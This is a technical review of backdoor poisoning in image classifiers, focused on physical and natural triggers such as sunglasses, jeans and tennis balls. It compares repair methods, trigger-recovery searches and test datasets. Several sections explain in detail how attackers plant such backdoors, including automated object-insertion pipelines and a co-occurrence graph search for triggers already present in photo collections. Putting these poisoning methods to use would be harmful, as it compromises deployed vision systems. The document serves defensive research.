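Dunnett and colleagues ran 288 tests with eight digital attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three levels of poisoning. With only two clean images per label, the median attack success rate after repair was 5.6%. The method was better than the three leading fine-tuning repairs at returning triggered images to their correct labels. Its median score for failure to recover these labels, where 0 is a full recovery, was 38.9, compared with 55.3 to 57.7 for the others. However, clean accuracy fell substantially, by a median of 17.3%.

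The ranking changed with more data (100 images per label). FT-SAM then had a lower attack success rate than the pruning method (3.3% against 4.2%), recovered more correct labels and caused no median loss of clean accuracy. Pruning is therefore most useful when the defender has very few images.

None of the eight triggers was a real object. On vision transformers, a newer type of network without convolutional channels, the method removed BadNets backdoors, but the input-aware trigger still worked on at least 67% of images after repair.

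### Cleaning the image instead of the model

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and remove triggers from incoming images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy described a way to do this in September 2026, called TRIM, which needs no clean images. TRIM divides each incoming image into regions, paints over one region at a time and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It then paints over all the regions that changed the prediction and uses the new one.

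TRIM handles a trigger that varies between pictures because it finds new regions for each one. In one test against VSSC, an attack that adds a fitting object to each image, TRIM cut the attack's success rate from 91.61% to 5.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.73%. The input-aware trigger was harder to isolate and still worked 16.34% of the time.

These objects were not photographed as part of the scene, and the attack labelled "physical" is a simulated patch. Real sunglasses could be harder for TRIM to handle, because it skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture and because repainting the area around the eyes may itself change a face recogniser's answer. Each high-quality repainting takes almost six seconds, although TRIM stores the regions it has already checked and needs fewer repaintings over time.

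*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) proposes a related runtime defence that corrects the model's internal features and leaves the picture unchanged.

### Does repair without a mask make realistic masks unnecessary?

The best evidence that a defence might work without estimating the trigger's appearance comes from the prototype, which reduced attack success below 5% for sunglasses that people had actually worn. If that result holds up, a defender doesn't need to solve the difficult problem of drawing a convincing object on a face.

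Amula and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the direction between prototypes with one calculated from a synthetic trigger. For the face coverings, this version left an attack success rate of 56.67%, compared with 3.33% for the basic method. They attribute its poor results on semantic triggers to the quality of the recovered trigger. The face coverings came in several designs and varied more than the single tattoo, so one recovered trigger could miss more of that variation.

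This comparison supports the objection only against poor synthetic triggers. It doesn't show how the method would perform with good ones, such as varied face coverings fitted properly to each face. The same version also reduced attack success to 0.85% for sunglasses and 1.3% for the tattoo, both slightly below the basic method's results. Its main problem there was clean accuracy, which fell to 59.07% and 48.86%.

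Clean accuracy is also the strongest reason to keep working on realistic masks. The prototype defence discourages any movement towards the attacker's label, including movement that helps to classify ordinary faces. A retraining image with a realistic object teaches the model something more specific, such as that a person wearing sunglasses is still the same person. Such images might remove a backdoor with less loss of clean accuracy. The effect of ordinary glasses in Wenger and colleagues' training data suggests this, but their experiment did not test repair.

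Defenses that don't use trigger masks can also fail to remove the backdoor. Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers still worked after two such defenses, BAN and NAD.

A direct comparison would take one model with a backdoor triggered by real sunglasses and repair three copies of it, one with the prototype defence, one with a mask from trigger inversion, and one with object-shaped masks with pictures of many different sunglasses. A fourth copy, retrained on correctly labelled photographs of people wearing the attacker's pair, would show how much a perfect synthetic trigger could achieve. The published tests of these methods don't include this comparison, so they don't show how much accuracy a realistic mask would save.

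## What would it take to generate masks that resemble real objects?

To retrain a model against a real object, a defender needs a mask shaped like something a person could put in the scene. The object must appear where it would in a photograph, and the image must keep its correct label. Existing tools can meet most of these requirements one at a time. The hardest is that the object must also activate the backdoor in the specific model being repaired.

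### Outline and placement

Trigger inversion treats every pixel of the mask as a separate unknown, so the search does not favour masks shaped like real objects. A simple alternative is to cut an object out of a photograph. The object's outline defines the mask, which is 1 inside and 0 outside, and the object's colours become the pattern.

A defender could use a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions, to cut objects out of ordinary pictures. Segment Anything is one such model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use it to find possible triggers in incoming images, and it produces about 52 candidate regions per ImageNet photograph. Some triggers have no fixed outline, however. Abbasi and colleagues include clothing colour among semantic triggers, and a mask for "red shirt" would have to follow the shirt's outline in each photograph.

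The cut-out then has to fit each new picture. For a face seen from the front, one transformation is enough:

p′ = s·R(θ)·p + t

Here p is a point on the cut-out, s is the scale, R(θ) is a rotation by angle θ, t is a shift, and p′ is the point's new position. Two matched pairs of points determine s, θ and t. Suppose the centres of the lenses are 45 pixels apart on a cut-out of sunglasses, and the eyes in a photograph are at (85, 100) and (139, 106). The eyes are 54.3 pixels apart, so the scale is 54.3 ÷ 45 = 1.21, and the line between them slopes by 6.3°. The defender applies the same transformation to the mask and the pattern. Pixels along the new edge get mask values between 0 and 1, which softens the join.

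When the head turns, the far lens of a pair of glasses looks narrower than the near one. Scaling and rotation can't reproduce that, but a perspective transformation can if it has four matched points. This transformation treats the glasses as flat, so a large turn calls for a three-dimensional model of the face.

### Light, shadow and occlusion

The defender can match the lighting by brightening or darkening the pattern to suit the surrounding skin. A shadow is a second stamp with a black pattern and a faint mask. With a mask value of 0.2, a skin pixel of brightness 150 becomes 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 = 120. The defender applies the shadow first, then the object on top.

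For hair that falls across the sunglasses, the defender removes part of the mask:

m = mₒ·(1 − h)

mₒ is the object's own mask, and h is a mask of whatever is in front of it. Where hair covers a pixel completely, h is 1, m is 0 and the original pixel stays. A segmentation model can outline the hair, but the defender still has to decide whether it passes in front of the glasses or behind them.

It isn't clear how much of this work is necessary. The pasted sunglasses in Wenger and colleagues' study had no proper shadows, yet a model trained on them responded to real sunglasses. But retraining to remove a backdoor carries a risk that planting one does not. If every retraining image with sunglasses has a hard, pasted edge, the model could learn to ignore only sunglasses with that edge and still respond to real ones. Varying the edges and the method of insertion would make this shortcut less useful.

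### Variation and the correct label

*Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors with computer-edited pictures and tested them on photographs of real objects. With 5% of the training images poisoned, a real tennis ball activated the backdoor 81% of the time, but a real book only 66%. The paper attributes the difference to appearance, since tennis balls are nearly identical while books vary in colour and thickness. To generate realistic masks, a defender would therefore need many examples of books but only a few of tennis balls.

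The object also mustn't hide what the label depends on. A sticker can go on the rim of a speed-limit sign, but not over the number. Yang and colleagues also found some generated pictures in which the main subject had disappeared. An attacker can tolerate a few of these, because the poisoned pictures get a false label anyway. But a defender who retrains on a picture of a tennis ball labelled "dog" teaches the model the wrong label.

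### The object has to activate this model's backdoor

To weaken a backdoor, the added object also has to activate it. Meeting only the earlier requirements would give a defender ordinary data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images to make a model more robust.

Retraining on objects that don't affect the model will change it very little, however realistic they look. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and its derivative with respect to the model's score for that label is p − 1. If the model already ignores a pair of glasses, p might be 0.99, so the image pushes the score with a strength of 0.01. If the glasses activate the backdoor, p might be 0.01, and the push is 0.99, or 99 times as strong.

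### A search with a realism term

One way to combine these requirements is to add a term to the Neural Cleanse search:

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m| − μ·log p(m, Δ | x)

The first two terms are the same as before. In the new term, p(m, Δ | x) measures how plausible the object is in the picture x, and μ sets how much plausibility counts. Because p depends on x, the mask can move and change from one picture to the next. The formula combines existing ideas and doesn't come from a published method.

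The size penalty and the realism term conflict because the smallest mask that works is rarely a whole object. Suppose a complete pair of sunglasses covers 2,700 pixels, and a 300-pixel fragment of one lens activates the backdoor equally well. With λ = 0.001, the size penalty is 2.7 for the sunglasses and 0.3 for the fragment. The search will choose the sunglasses only if the realism term favors them by more than 2.4. If log p is higher by 12 for the sunglasses, μ must be greater than 0.2.

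Raising μ too far causes the opposite problem, where the search returns a plausible object that doesn't activate the backdoor. For a face, the most plausible addition may be no object, since most people in photographs aren't wearing sunglasses. The defender should therefore measure plausibility on the assumption that some object is present. Even then, a measure based on ordinary photographs could rank the attacker's object low, because attackers have good reason to choose something uncommon. The defender could also limit the size penalty to masks larger than the object would normally be.

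After the search, the defender retrains the model on many versions of the objects it found:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, T(xⱼ; o, τ), yⱼ)

T puts the object o on the clean image xⱼ. The settings τ cover the object's position, size, angle, lighting and occlusion, and yⱼ is the correct label. The defender samples a new object and new settings for each image, favouring objects that activate the backdoor. Retraining changes which objects activate it, so the defender must repeat the search between rounds.

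### Counting the candidates

In a 224×224-pixel face image, a 90×30-pixel region for sunglasses covers 2,700 of 50,176 pixels, or 5.4%. If the defender considers 50 objects, 20 positions, five scales and five lighting conditions, there are 50 × 20 × 5 × 5 = 25,000 variants.

Trying each variant on 200 clean faces takes five million predictions, or about 83 minutes at an assumed 1,000 predictions a second. Each prediction gives scores for all labels at once, so, unlike in trigger inversion, the time doesn't grow with the number of labels. A full search is therefore possible with simple cut-outs and a coarse grid. Adding five angles and five degrees of occlusion would increase the time to about 35 hours.

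A full search would take too long if a generative model had to draw each picture. TRIM, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence that paints over suspicious regions, takes almost six seconds per high-quality repainting, so five million edits would take about 340 days. The defender has to sample and rank instead, for example by screening rough cut-outs on a few faces and using the generator only for the objects that look most suspicious.

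### Searching a library of real objects

Raj and colleagues had already built a search of this kind, which they first presented in 2021. In terms of the formula above, their search gives every object in a library the same plausibility and everything else zero.

Their method begins with an ordinary search for a raw pattern that sends 200 clean faces to one label. The search penalises both size and total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty on total variation favours connected patches over scattered dots. The method then slides each library object across the raw pattern at several scales and finds the position where the colours match best. It stamps the objects on clean faces and ranks them by how often the model gives the chosen label. In the example above, this matching would replace the 20 positions with one for each scale, which cuts the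 25,000 variants to 1,250.

They tested the method on 50 face recognisers, each backdoored with a different accessory, such as a hat, a bow tie or a fake moustache. The defender's library held 50 similar accessories but none of the attacker's own. Its red sunglasses, for instance, were a different model from the attacker's. The most important requirement for repair is that the recovered object triggers the backdoor. It produced the attacker's label on more than 80% of images in 92% of cases, compared with 82% of cases for the brute-force search.

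The raw pattern helped more as the search grew harder. Raj and colleagues measured how often the first five candidates included an object of the right type and colour. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the library, this rate fell from 74% to 68% for their method and from 56% to 38% for brute force. They also tried backdoors that needed two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie. Their method found a combination that worked more than 80% of the time for eight of the ten models, and brute force did so for one.

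The total-variation penalty is a crude way to favor realistic masks, and it raised top-five accuracy from 66% to 74%. It also made the raw patterns larger, which fits the conflict between making masks small and making them resemble objects.

The method also flagged half of the clean networks at the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored ones. Raj and colleagues take this as a sign that the clean networks have unintended backdoors. That is plausible, but a defender could do a lot of needless retraining against objects that no attacker chose.

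A library of accessories also can't include every object an attacker might use. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that inversion methods fail on new kinds of trigger because they rely on assumptions about how attackers make triggers, and using a fixed list of accessories is a strong assumption. All the tests used digital pictures of aligned faces, with each accessory stamped in one place. Raj and colleagues did not photograph anyone wearing the objects.

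### Using a diffusion model as the measure of realism

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It has learned from millions of images what pictures usually look like, so it could supply the realism term without a list of objects.

*DISTIL* is the closest published method to the formula above. At each step, it nudges the emerging picture in the direction that raises this quantity:

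log f(yₜ | x) − log f(yₛ | x)

In this formula, x is the picture being generated, f gives the suspect model's probability for a label, yₜ is the label under test, and yₛ is another label that the trigger should suppress. The diffusion model's steps move x towards likely pictures. Together, the formula and these steps roughly favour pictures with a high value of log p(x) + log f(yₜ | x) − log f(yₛ | x), where log p(x) serves as the realism term. The method also adds random noise before querying the suspect model, to discourage fragile patterns that work only as adversarial examples.

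With the same clean data and settings, *DISTIL* averaged 83.7% accuracy over six rounds of a public backdoor-detection competition when it used the diffusion model, compared with 65.9% when it searched the pixels directly.

The evidence on repair is less clear. *DISTIL* also reports using the recovered triggers, with correct labels and 1% of the clean data, to unlearn backdoors in ten CIFAR-10 models. The average attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 8.6%, while with Neural Cleanse triggers it fell to 25.5%. But BTI-DBF, which separates the features behind ordinary predictions from the rest and uses no diffusion model, reached 10.5%. Most of the improvement over Neural Cleanse therefore doesn't require a realistic image generator.

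"Realistic" has a limited meaning here too. The method generates a whole pattern and adds it to the image, without giving it an outline or accounting for where an object would belong. Its benchmarks contain coloured polygons, photo filters and other digital triggers, so they don't test whether it could recover a real object such as a hat. *InverTune* (2025), which repairs models that match images with text, uses the word even more loosely. The trigger it recovers makes "realistic images" in the sense that the trigger's pixel values stay within the range the model accepts.

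### Pipelines that insert objects into pictures

The most convincing synthetic objects come from research on attacks. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated choosing an object and adding it to thousands of photographs. They call the result a VSSC trigger, after the initials in the title.

A language model first lists common objects that would look natural in pictures with any of the dataset's labels. The pipeline tries adding each object to some trial pictures and keeps the objects for which at least half of the edits succeed. A generative model then adds the chosen object to each training picture, setting its position, size and lighting based on the scene. Finally, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, checks that the object is present and suits the background.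 The pipeline retries failed edits and discards those that keep failing.

These checks matter because many edits fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to poison 10% of the data by adding a food bag to dog photographs, but they got enough usable pictures to poison only 0.91%. In another test, the final check raised the attack success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues extended the pipeline. They show each photograph to a vision-language model and ask which five objects would suit it, so the suggestions reflect the background as well as the label. They recommend objects suggested for 10% to 50% of the pictures, because more common ones would set off the backdoor by accident. They choose the best edits with a scoring model, trained on human preferences, that compares each picture with a short description of the subject and the object.

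Both groups tested their backdoors on photographs of real objects. The table shows attack success rates for the same type of network with 5% of the training images poisoned. The first four rows are from Wang, Chen and colleagues, and the last two are from Yang and colleagues.

| Object | Subject of the pictures | Inserted by software | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | Dog breeds | 95.65% | 65.00% |
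| Harness | Dog breeds | 89.69% | 61.00% |
| Nuts | Food | 93.91% | 60.00% |
| Strawberry | Food | 91.15% | 62.00% |
| Tennis ball | Animals and household items | 76.80% | 80.53% |
| Book | Animals and household items | 75.60% | 66.47% |

The generated objects clearly share features with real ones, since real objects activated the backdoor even though the models had never seen one as a trigger during poisoning. But the success rate for the first four objects fell by about 30 percentage points in real photographs, so the generated versions did not cover the full range of real flowers or nuts. Poisoning 30% of the images raised the success rate for real objects to between 81% and 89%.

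The results were better for faces. Wang, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for a model that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Real green glasses triggered the backdoor 80.52% of the time and real bandanas 91.64%. When they instead blended a picture of the glasses onto the training faces, real glasses worked 63.31% of the time. The generated glasses were better placed and more varied, but they were also more opaque than the faint overlay, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

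### What a defender could reuse

The defender could use the list of suitable objects as their library, since an attacker who asks a language model the same question will probably get a similar list. The insertion step could produce the retraining pictures because it handles placement, perspective and light without separate rules for each.

The quality check also needs to test whether the original subject is still recognisable. The description Yang and colleagues use for scoring partly covers this, because it names both the subject and the object. Editing the defender's own photographs is safer than generating whole scenes. Models that Yang and colleagues trained on fully generated pictures classified over 99% of similar pictures correctly, but only 56% to 64% of real photographs without a trigger.

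Neither pipeline queries a suspect model, because an attacker doesn't need to. A defender would have to add that step, perhaps by ranking the objects with Raj and colleagues' method and then inserting the highest-ranked ones properly.

TRIM could also supply masks. If an attacker uses the trigger on a deployed model, TRIM may find the object and outline it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy store only a numerical description of each region for later comparison, but a defender could keep the pixels too. These would show the attacker's actual object in real lighting, and the defender would already know that removing it changes the prediction. Someone would have to review the saved regions, because TRIM wrongly flagged 6.19% of clean images in the VSSC test.

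No one appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, in which a defender searches for a realistic object that activates the backdoor, retrains the model with varied versions of it, and tests the model on photographs of the real trigger. The library search stops before retraining, *DISTIL* retrains only against digital triggers, and the insertion pipelines plant backdoors instead of removing them.

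Wang, Chen and colleagues tried repairing a model with i-BAU, an unlearning method that doesn't use object-shaped masks and instead retrains the model against adversarial changes to its images. It cut the success rate of the inserted harness from 89.69% to 1.38%, but the repaired model recognised only 51.23% of the dogs wearing one, compared with 79.20% of dogs in clean pictures. Retraining on correctly labelled dogs in harnesses would address that gap directly. But editing the harnesses into the pictures may have caused part of the gap, since the experiment doesn't show how well a clean model recognises the same edited dogs.

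### Teaching the model to ignore useful features

Retraining with an object added to every kind of picture teaches the model that the object is unrelated to the label, even when the two are related. For example, the food dataset in the VSSC experiments has a label for fruit and vegetables. A defender who adds strawberries to pictures of bread, soup and meat, and keeps the original labels, may make the model worse at recognising fruit.

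A realism term can make this mistake more likely. If the defender searches for a realistic object that makes a road-sign model output "stop", the best solution is a stop sign. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy face a similar problem with TRIM, which skips large regions to avoid painting over the main subject. With no size limit, 4.5% of clean ImageNet pictures were visibly damaged, compared with 1.0% to 1.6% for limits close to the one they chose.

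Sunglasses are small enough to pass a size limit, but they cover the eyes. If a large share of the retraining faces wear them, a face recogniser may rely more on the mouth and jaw and become less accurate on uncovered faces. The defender can limit this by keeping most of the retraining pictures free of added objects and checking clean accuracy after each round.

The defender should also ask whether each object would justify the model's label. A red hat doesn't justify naming a particular person, so it belongs in the retraining set, but a stop sign justifies the label "stop" and should be left out. Some cases are harder, such as the earlier example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every photograph. Retraining against the glasses makes sense for a model that unlocks a door, but much less for one that sorts family photographs, where the glasses are useful evidence of who the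 person is.

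## Where do test images with natural triggers come from?

To test whether a repair works against a real object, researchers need pictures of that object alongside the things the model classifies. Software can stamp a white square on any photograph, but few collections show the same sunglasses on many people or the same book beside many dogs. Researchers stage such photographs, search existing collections for pictures that contain both objects, or use a generative model to add the object.

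| | Staged photographs | Existing photographs | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real object in an arranged scene | Real object in an ordinary scene | Artificial object in a real scene |
| Main cost | Volunteers, objects and time | Accurate labels for every object | Computing power and quality checks |
| Control | Object, position and background | Only a choice among existing pictures | Object and scene, but its position only loosely |
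| Matching picture without the trigger | Yes, with a second photograph | Rarely | Yes, the original |
| Main weakness | Few people and objects | Wrong labels, and scenes that give the trigger away | Missing objects and visible artefacts |

### Staged photographs

Wenger and colleagues kept the 3,205 photographs from their face study on a secure server for their own use, so other researchers cannot simply test a repair on them.

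*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* uses a larger staged collection and describes an attack that needs neither false labels nor visible triggers in the training data. Its face set has 21,238 images, more than six times as many as the earlier one, but it also shows only ten volunteers and seven accessories, so the extra images tell us little about how a repair would work on other people. The collection also has 2,000 cat pictures, 1,500 of them with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

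Staging many photographs takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures would require 65,000 photographs. A test set can be far smaller, but pictures of people or animals may still require approval from an ethics board. *CIS-BA* (2025), which proposes an attack on object detectors, notes that two earlier studies with a T-shirt as the trigger used many real photographs and then added more from situations where the attack had worked poorly.

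The choice of objects is also narrow. Abbasi and colleagues list T-shirts, sticky notes, several kinds of sticker, cargo bags and exercise balls among the physical triggers researchers have used. These are easy for researchers and attackers to buy and carry, but they are a small sample of what an attacker could choose.

### Finding a trigger in existing photographs

In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), Wenger and colleagues searched two public photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for pictures that already contain a suitable trigger. Open Images has about 1.7 million pictures, with labels for all the objects in each one.

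A useful trigger has to appear with many other kinds of object, and often enough with each to provide training pictures. To find one, the researchers turn the collection into a graph in which each point represents a kind of object. A line connects two kinds of object that appear in the same picture, and its weight is the number of pictures they share. The method ignores lines with a weight below 15, so a few chance pairings don't make an object look well connected.

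The next step measures each object's centrality, or how well connected it is. The simplest measure counts an object's lines. Another, called betweenness, counts how often the object lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose the collection has few pictures of a guitar with a horse, but many of jeans with each. The shortest path from "guitar" to "horse" then runs through "jeans". Betweenness gave the most consistent results across the two collections. In Open Images, its top three usable triggers were wheels, jeans and chairs.

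The researchers then choose the classes to poison from the objects connected to the trigger. They avoid classes that often appear together. If many guitar pictures also show a microphone, the model may associate the microphone with the attacker's label, and a picture of both has no single correct answer. The researchers therefore look for the largest group of classes with no lines between them. Finding the exact answer can take impractically long on a large graph, so they approximate it. With jeans as the trigger, their example group is guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, high heels, scarf, skateboard, balloon and horse.

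The last step is to relabel the pictures that contain the trigger. A picture of a guitar with jeans gets the attacker's label, such as "horse", while one without jeans keeps the label "guitar". Most of the experiments used ten classes with at least 250 clean pictures each, and 20% of the training data was mislabelled. With exactly 250 per class, that means 2,500 clean pictures and 625 with the trigger, and nobody has to take or edit a photograph to get them.

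### How well the backdoors work

Averaged over the three Open Images triggers, the backdoored models classified 72% of clean pictures correctly and gave the attacker's label to 68% of pictures with the trigger. Models without a backdoor classified 79% of clean pictures correctly. Wenger and colleagues call the 68% figure "trigger accuracy", but it is an attack success rate, so a higher number means a stronger backdoor.

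Jeans worked better than the average. With the same ResNet50 architecture, the jeans models had a clean accuracy of 77% and an attack success rate of 75%. On three other architectures, the attack success rate ranged from 61% to 69%.

Choosing classes that seldom overlap mainly protects clean accuracy. Without this step, clean accuracy on Open Images was only 58%, and the attack success rate was 63%. On ImageNet, the step raised clean accuracy from 59% to 70% but lowered the attack success rate from 71% to 58%.

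These backdoors are weaker than the ones in the face study, where sunglasses triggered the backdoor at least 94% of the time. Jeans vary in colour and cut, and a guitar or a motorcycle may hide part of them. An attacker who always wears the same jeans gives the model a more consistent trigger, so tests on these pictures may understate how strong a deliberate physical attack would be.

### Why the method excludes hands

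Hands appear in pictures of almost everything people hold, so a search for well-connected objects is likely to find them. Wenger and colleagues removed "human hand", "human eye", "man", "woman" and similar labels from their candidates because people often include them in a picture by accident. A model with a backdoor triggered by hands would misclassify a large share of ordinary photographs, and its owner would probably notice. It would also be hard to find enough clean pictures of objects such as umbrellas without hands in them.

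However, the exclusion still leaves people in the pictures. Someone is usually wearing the jeans, so a model trained on this data may have learned to respond to legs, or to a person standing beside the guitar. We can't tell which from the reported accuracies. A tester could check with pictures of guitarists in skirts or shorts. If the model gives those the attacker's label too, retraining with a mask shaped like jeans would target only part of what activates the backdoor.

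Other triggers have the same problem. One ImageNet trigger is a chain-link fence, and its classes include tigers, cougars and toucans. A fence in front of a tiger suggests a zoo, so the model could be responding to bare ground, a concrete wall or anything else zoo pictures have in common. Staged photos of the same scene with and without the object can separate its effect from that of its surroundings.

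### Wrong labels

The co-occurrence method also depends on accurate labels for every object in a picture. People checked the labels in Open Images, but ImageNet's own labels name only one object per picture. To label the other objects, the researchers used another model's predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. This produced many errors. In 20 pictures they checked by hand, with about three labelled objects each, 14 labels were wrong and 16 objects were missed.

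If a picture contains jeans but isn't marked as containing them, it stays in the clean set with its correct label and trains the model to ignore jeans. If a picture of a guitar is wrongly marked as containing jeans, it gets the attacker's label without the trigger being present. The same mistakes distort the test results. If 10 of 100 supposedly triggered pictures contain no jeans and the model classifies those ten correctly, a backdoor that works every time jeans are present would score only 90%.

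### Defence tests on natural triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested the same four defences as in their face study, using three triggers from each collection. Neural Cleanse flagged the attacker's label in only 16% of the models. Activation Clustering identified 9.7% of the poisoned pictures, and STRIP identified 4.0%.

Spectral Signatures found 65.0% of the poisoned pictures, compared with 41% to 45% for the face photographs. But when the researchers deleted the flagged pictures and retrained the models, attack success fell by only 4% on average. As in the face study, the poisoned pictures that the filter missed were probably enough to plant the backdoor again. With 20% of the data poisoned and 65% of that removed, the missed pictures would make up about 8% of what is left.

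The Neural Cleanse result agrees with the earlier one on faces, and it matters more because it covers a wider range of scenes and objects. Neither study tested retraining with a recovered mask, but Wenger and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could run that test.

### Edited and generated pictures

Editing gives the tester a clean version of each triggered picture. If the model labels the original "cat" and the edited version "dog", the edit caused the change, though the cause may be an editing artefact rather than the added object. Some edits also damage the main subject or fail to add the object. A tester who doesn't remove these failed edits will underestimate how often the backdoor works.

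How software makes the pictures can also affect how well a defence appears to work. Yang and colleagues trained models on five kinds of subject, with dogs as the attacker's label. Some poisoned pictures were edited photographs, and others were entirely generated. They then applied Neural Cleanse, which flags scores above 2, and NAD, which repairs a model by training it to imitate a clean one.

| Trigger and type of picture | Neural Cleanse score | Attack success after NAD |
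|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, edited | 1.68 | 62.40% |
| Book, edited | 1.60 | 39.86% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 4.46 | 77.87% |
| Book, generated | 2.19 | 89.70% |

Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors planted with edited photographs but detected both planted with generated scenes. NAD did worse on the generated scenes, leaving a higher attack success rate than on the edited photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse did better on generated scenes because the generator drew larger objects, often in the foreground, while the editing software added smaller ones or put them in the background. Testing on only one kind of image would therefore give a misleading impression of both defences.

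Yang and colleagues measured the success rates after NAD on synthetic test images. They used their photographs of real tennis balls and books only to measure the original attack, where success rates differed between real and synthetic objects. The synthetic results are therefore only a rough guide to how the repaired models would respond to real objects.

If the same editing software makes the pictures for both the repair and the test, a failed repair can also pass the test, because the model may have learned to ignore only objects with that software's artefacts. At least some of the test pictures should therefore be photographs of the real object.

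### Recent datasets and the TrojAI models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that use real objects, but apparently no broad public collection of natural triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug to fool object detectors and varies the mug's position, size and angle of view during training, so that the backdoor works wherever the mug appears. The framework that Yang and colleagues presented in 2025 helps researchers make test images, but it doesn't replace a shared set of real ones. For traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues describe a curated set of physical-trigger images that Doan and colleagues used in 2024 to make an attack more realistic.

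TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that ran competitions to find backdoors, built more than 19,000 models for image, text and other tasks. The image triggers that Reese and colleagues describe are all digital. In the early rounds, software put a traffic sign on a street scene and then added a coloured polygon as the trigger. Other triggers were colour filters applied to the whole picture. The later object-detection rounds included real street scenes and gave some polygons a texture, but the polygons were still edited into the pictures.

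The programme also had a round on repairing image classifiers in June 2024. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public release from the US standards agency NIST, provides 288 models for developing repairs, and a known percentage of them have backdoors. These models are useful for comparing repairs under the same conditions, but a good result on polygon or filter triggers wouldn't show that a repair works on natural triggers such as jeans.

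Reese and colleagues report results on one model with natural triggers, an ImageNet classifier from an outside competition in 2024. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in it, eight of which used ordinary objects as triggers: a fork, an apple, a sandwich, a doughnut, a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Attack success rates for these eight ranged from 17.6% for the chair to 42.8% for the doughnut, compared with 92% to 98% for the four patch triggers. The natural-trigger backdoors are therefore weak, although even 17.6% is far above chance with 1,000 labels.

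The competition tested whether people could recognise the triggers that different methods recovered. Researchers in the TrojAI programme entered a method called FEUD, which first uses the model's gradients to create a rough patch. A second model describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses the patch and description to draw a clearer picture. The organisers showed the results to 100 people, who chose from eight possible answers.

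With FEUD's pictures, 88% of participants recognised the sandwich, 85% the fork and 76% the doughnut, but only 3% the apple. Guessing would give 12.5%. These results are encouraging for realistic masks because the search started from the model, not from a list of objects. However, the survey only measured whether people could recognise the object. It didn't test whether the redrawn picture still activated the backdoor, and FEUD doesn't include any retraining.

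### Natural weaknesses that nobody planted

Existing photographs can also help find natural backdoors in clean models. Reese and colleagues explored this with a classifier of satellite pictures, using a public collection that records the time, location and cloud cover of each picture. They looked for conditions under which the model made unusually many or few mistakes on one kind of building or site. Their score is:

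S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of pictures, n and n′ are the sizes of those groups, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the model misclassifies 60 of 200 airports under heavy cloud and 30 of 200 under clear skies. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.15, the combined rate is 0.225, and the score is about 3.6. A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison.

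For military sites, comparing pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 with those from the rest of the day gave a score of −14.3. Reese and colleagues treat the time of day as a significant weakness for this class. But they tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the evidence. They also assumed that the recorded attributes were independent, but satellite pictures from a given hour may come disproportionately from certain places.

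This approach needs no staging or editing, but it finds conditions associated with errors in general rather than a trigger that produces one chosen label. The time of day changes light and shadow across the whole picture, so a mask for a single object couldn't reproduce its effect.

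## How can mitigation be measured when the trigger is natural?

Adding a white square to the corner of a photograph will almost never change the prediction of a model without a backdoor. If the square makes a model predict the attacker's label, a backdoor is the obvious explanation. A natural trigger such as sunglasses can change a model's prediction for other reasons, so the attack success rate alone is a poor measure of how well a repair worked.

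### Why the attack success rate is ambiguous

Sunglasses can make even an unpoisoned model output the attacker's label. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, measured this using 21,238 face photographs of ten volunteers. They chose as the target a volunteer who wore black eyeglasses in most of the training photographs. They then tested 121 new photographs of another volunteer wearing sunglasses. This volunteer had worn nothing on the face in the clean training data. Without any poisoned training images, a ResNet50 model gave the target's name to 26.21% of these new photographs and a VGG16 model to 15.51%. Random guessing among the ten names would do so for 10%.

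Dao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the target's eyeglasses resemble the sunglasses. To test this, they added 23 photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training data, and the attack success rate was 61.54%. They then removed the 34 photographs of the target whose features were closest to those of the other volunteer in sunglasses, and the rate fell to 5.98%. Removing 34 photographs at random left it at 69.96%. The 34 closest photographs probably included many of the 23 added ones, but removing only the added ones should have returned the rate to about 26%, so some of the target's ordinary photographs must have contributed too.

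The other cause is that sunglasses hide part of the face, which affects recognition more for some people than for others. On photographs of two more volunteers in sunglasses, a clean model had an average loss of 0.6855 for one and 0.0038 for the other. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 99.6% for the correct name. Heat maps showed that the model recognised the first volunteer mainly by the area around the eyes and the second by the right cheek. The attack success rate after a repair therefore depends partly on who is in the test photographs.

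A natural trigger can also be a good reason for a model to choose the attacker's label. Suppose the trigger is strawberries and the attacker's label is "fruit". A clean model might reasonably label a cake covered in strawberries as fruit, but that answer would still count toward the attack success rate.

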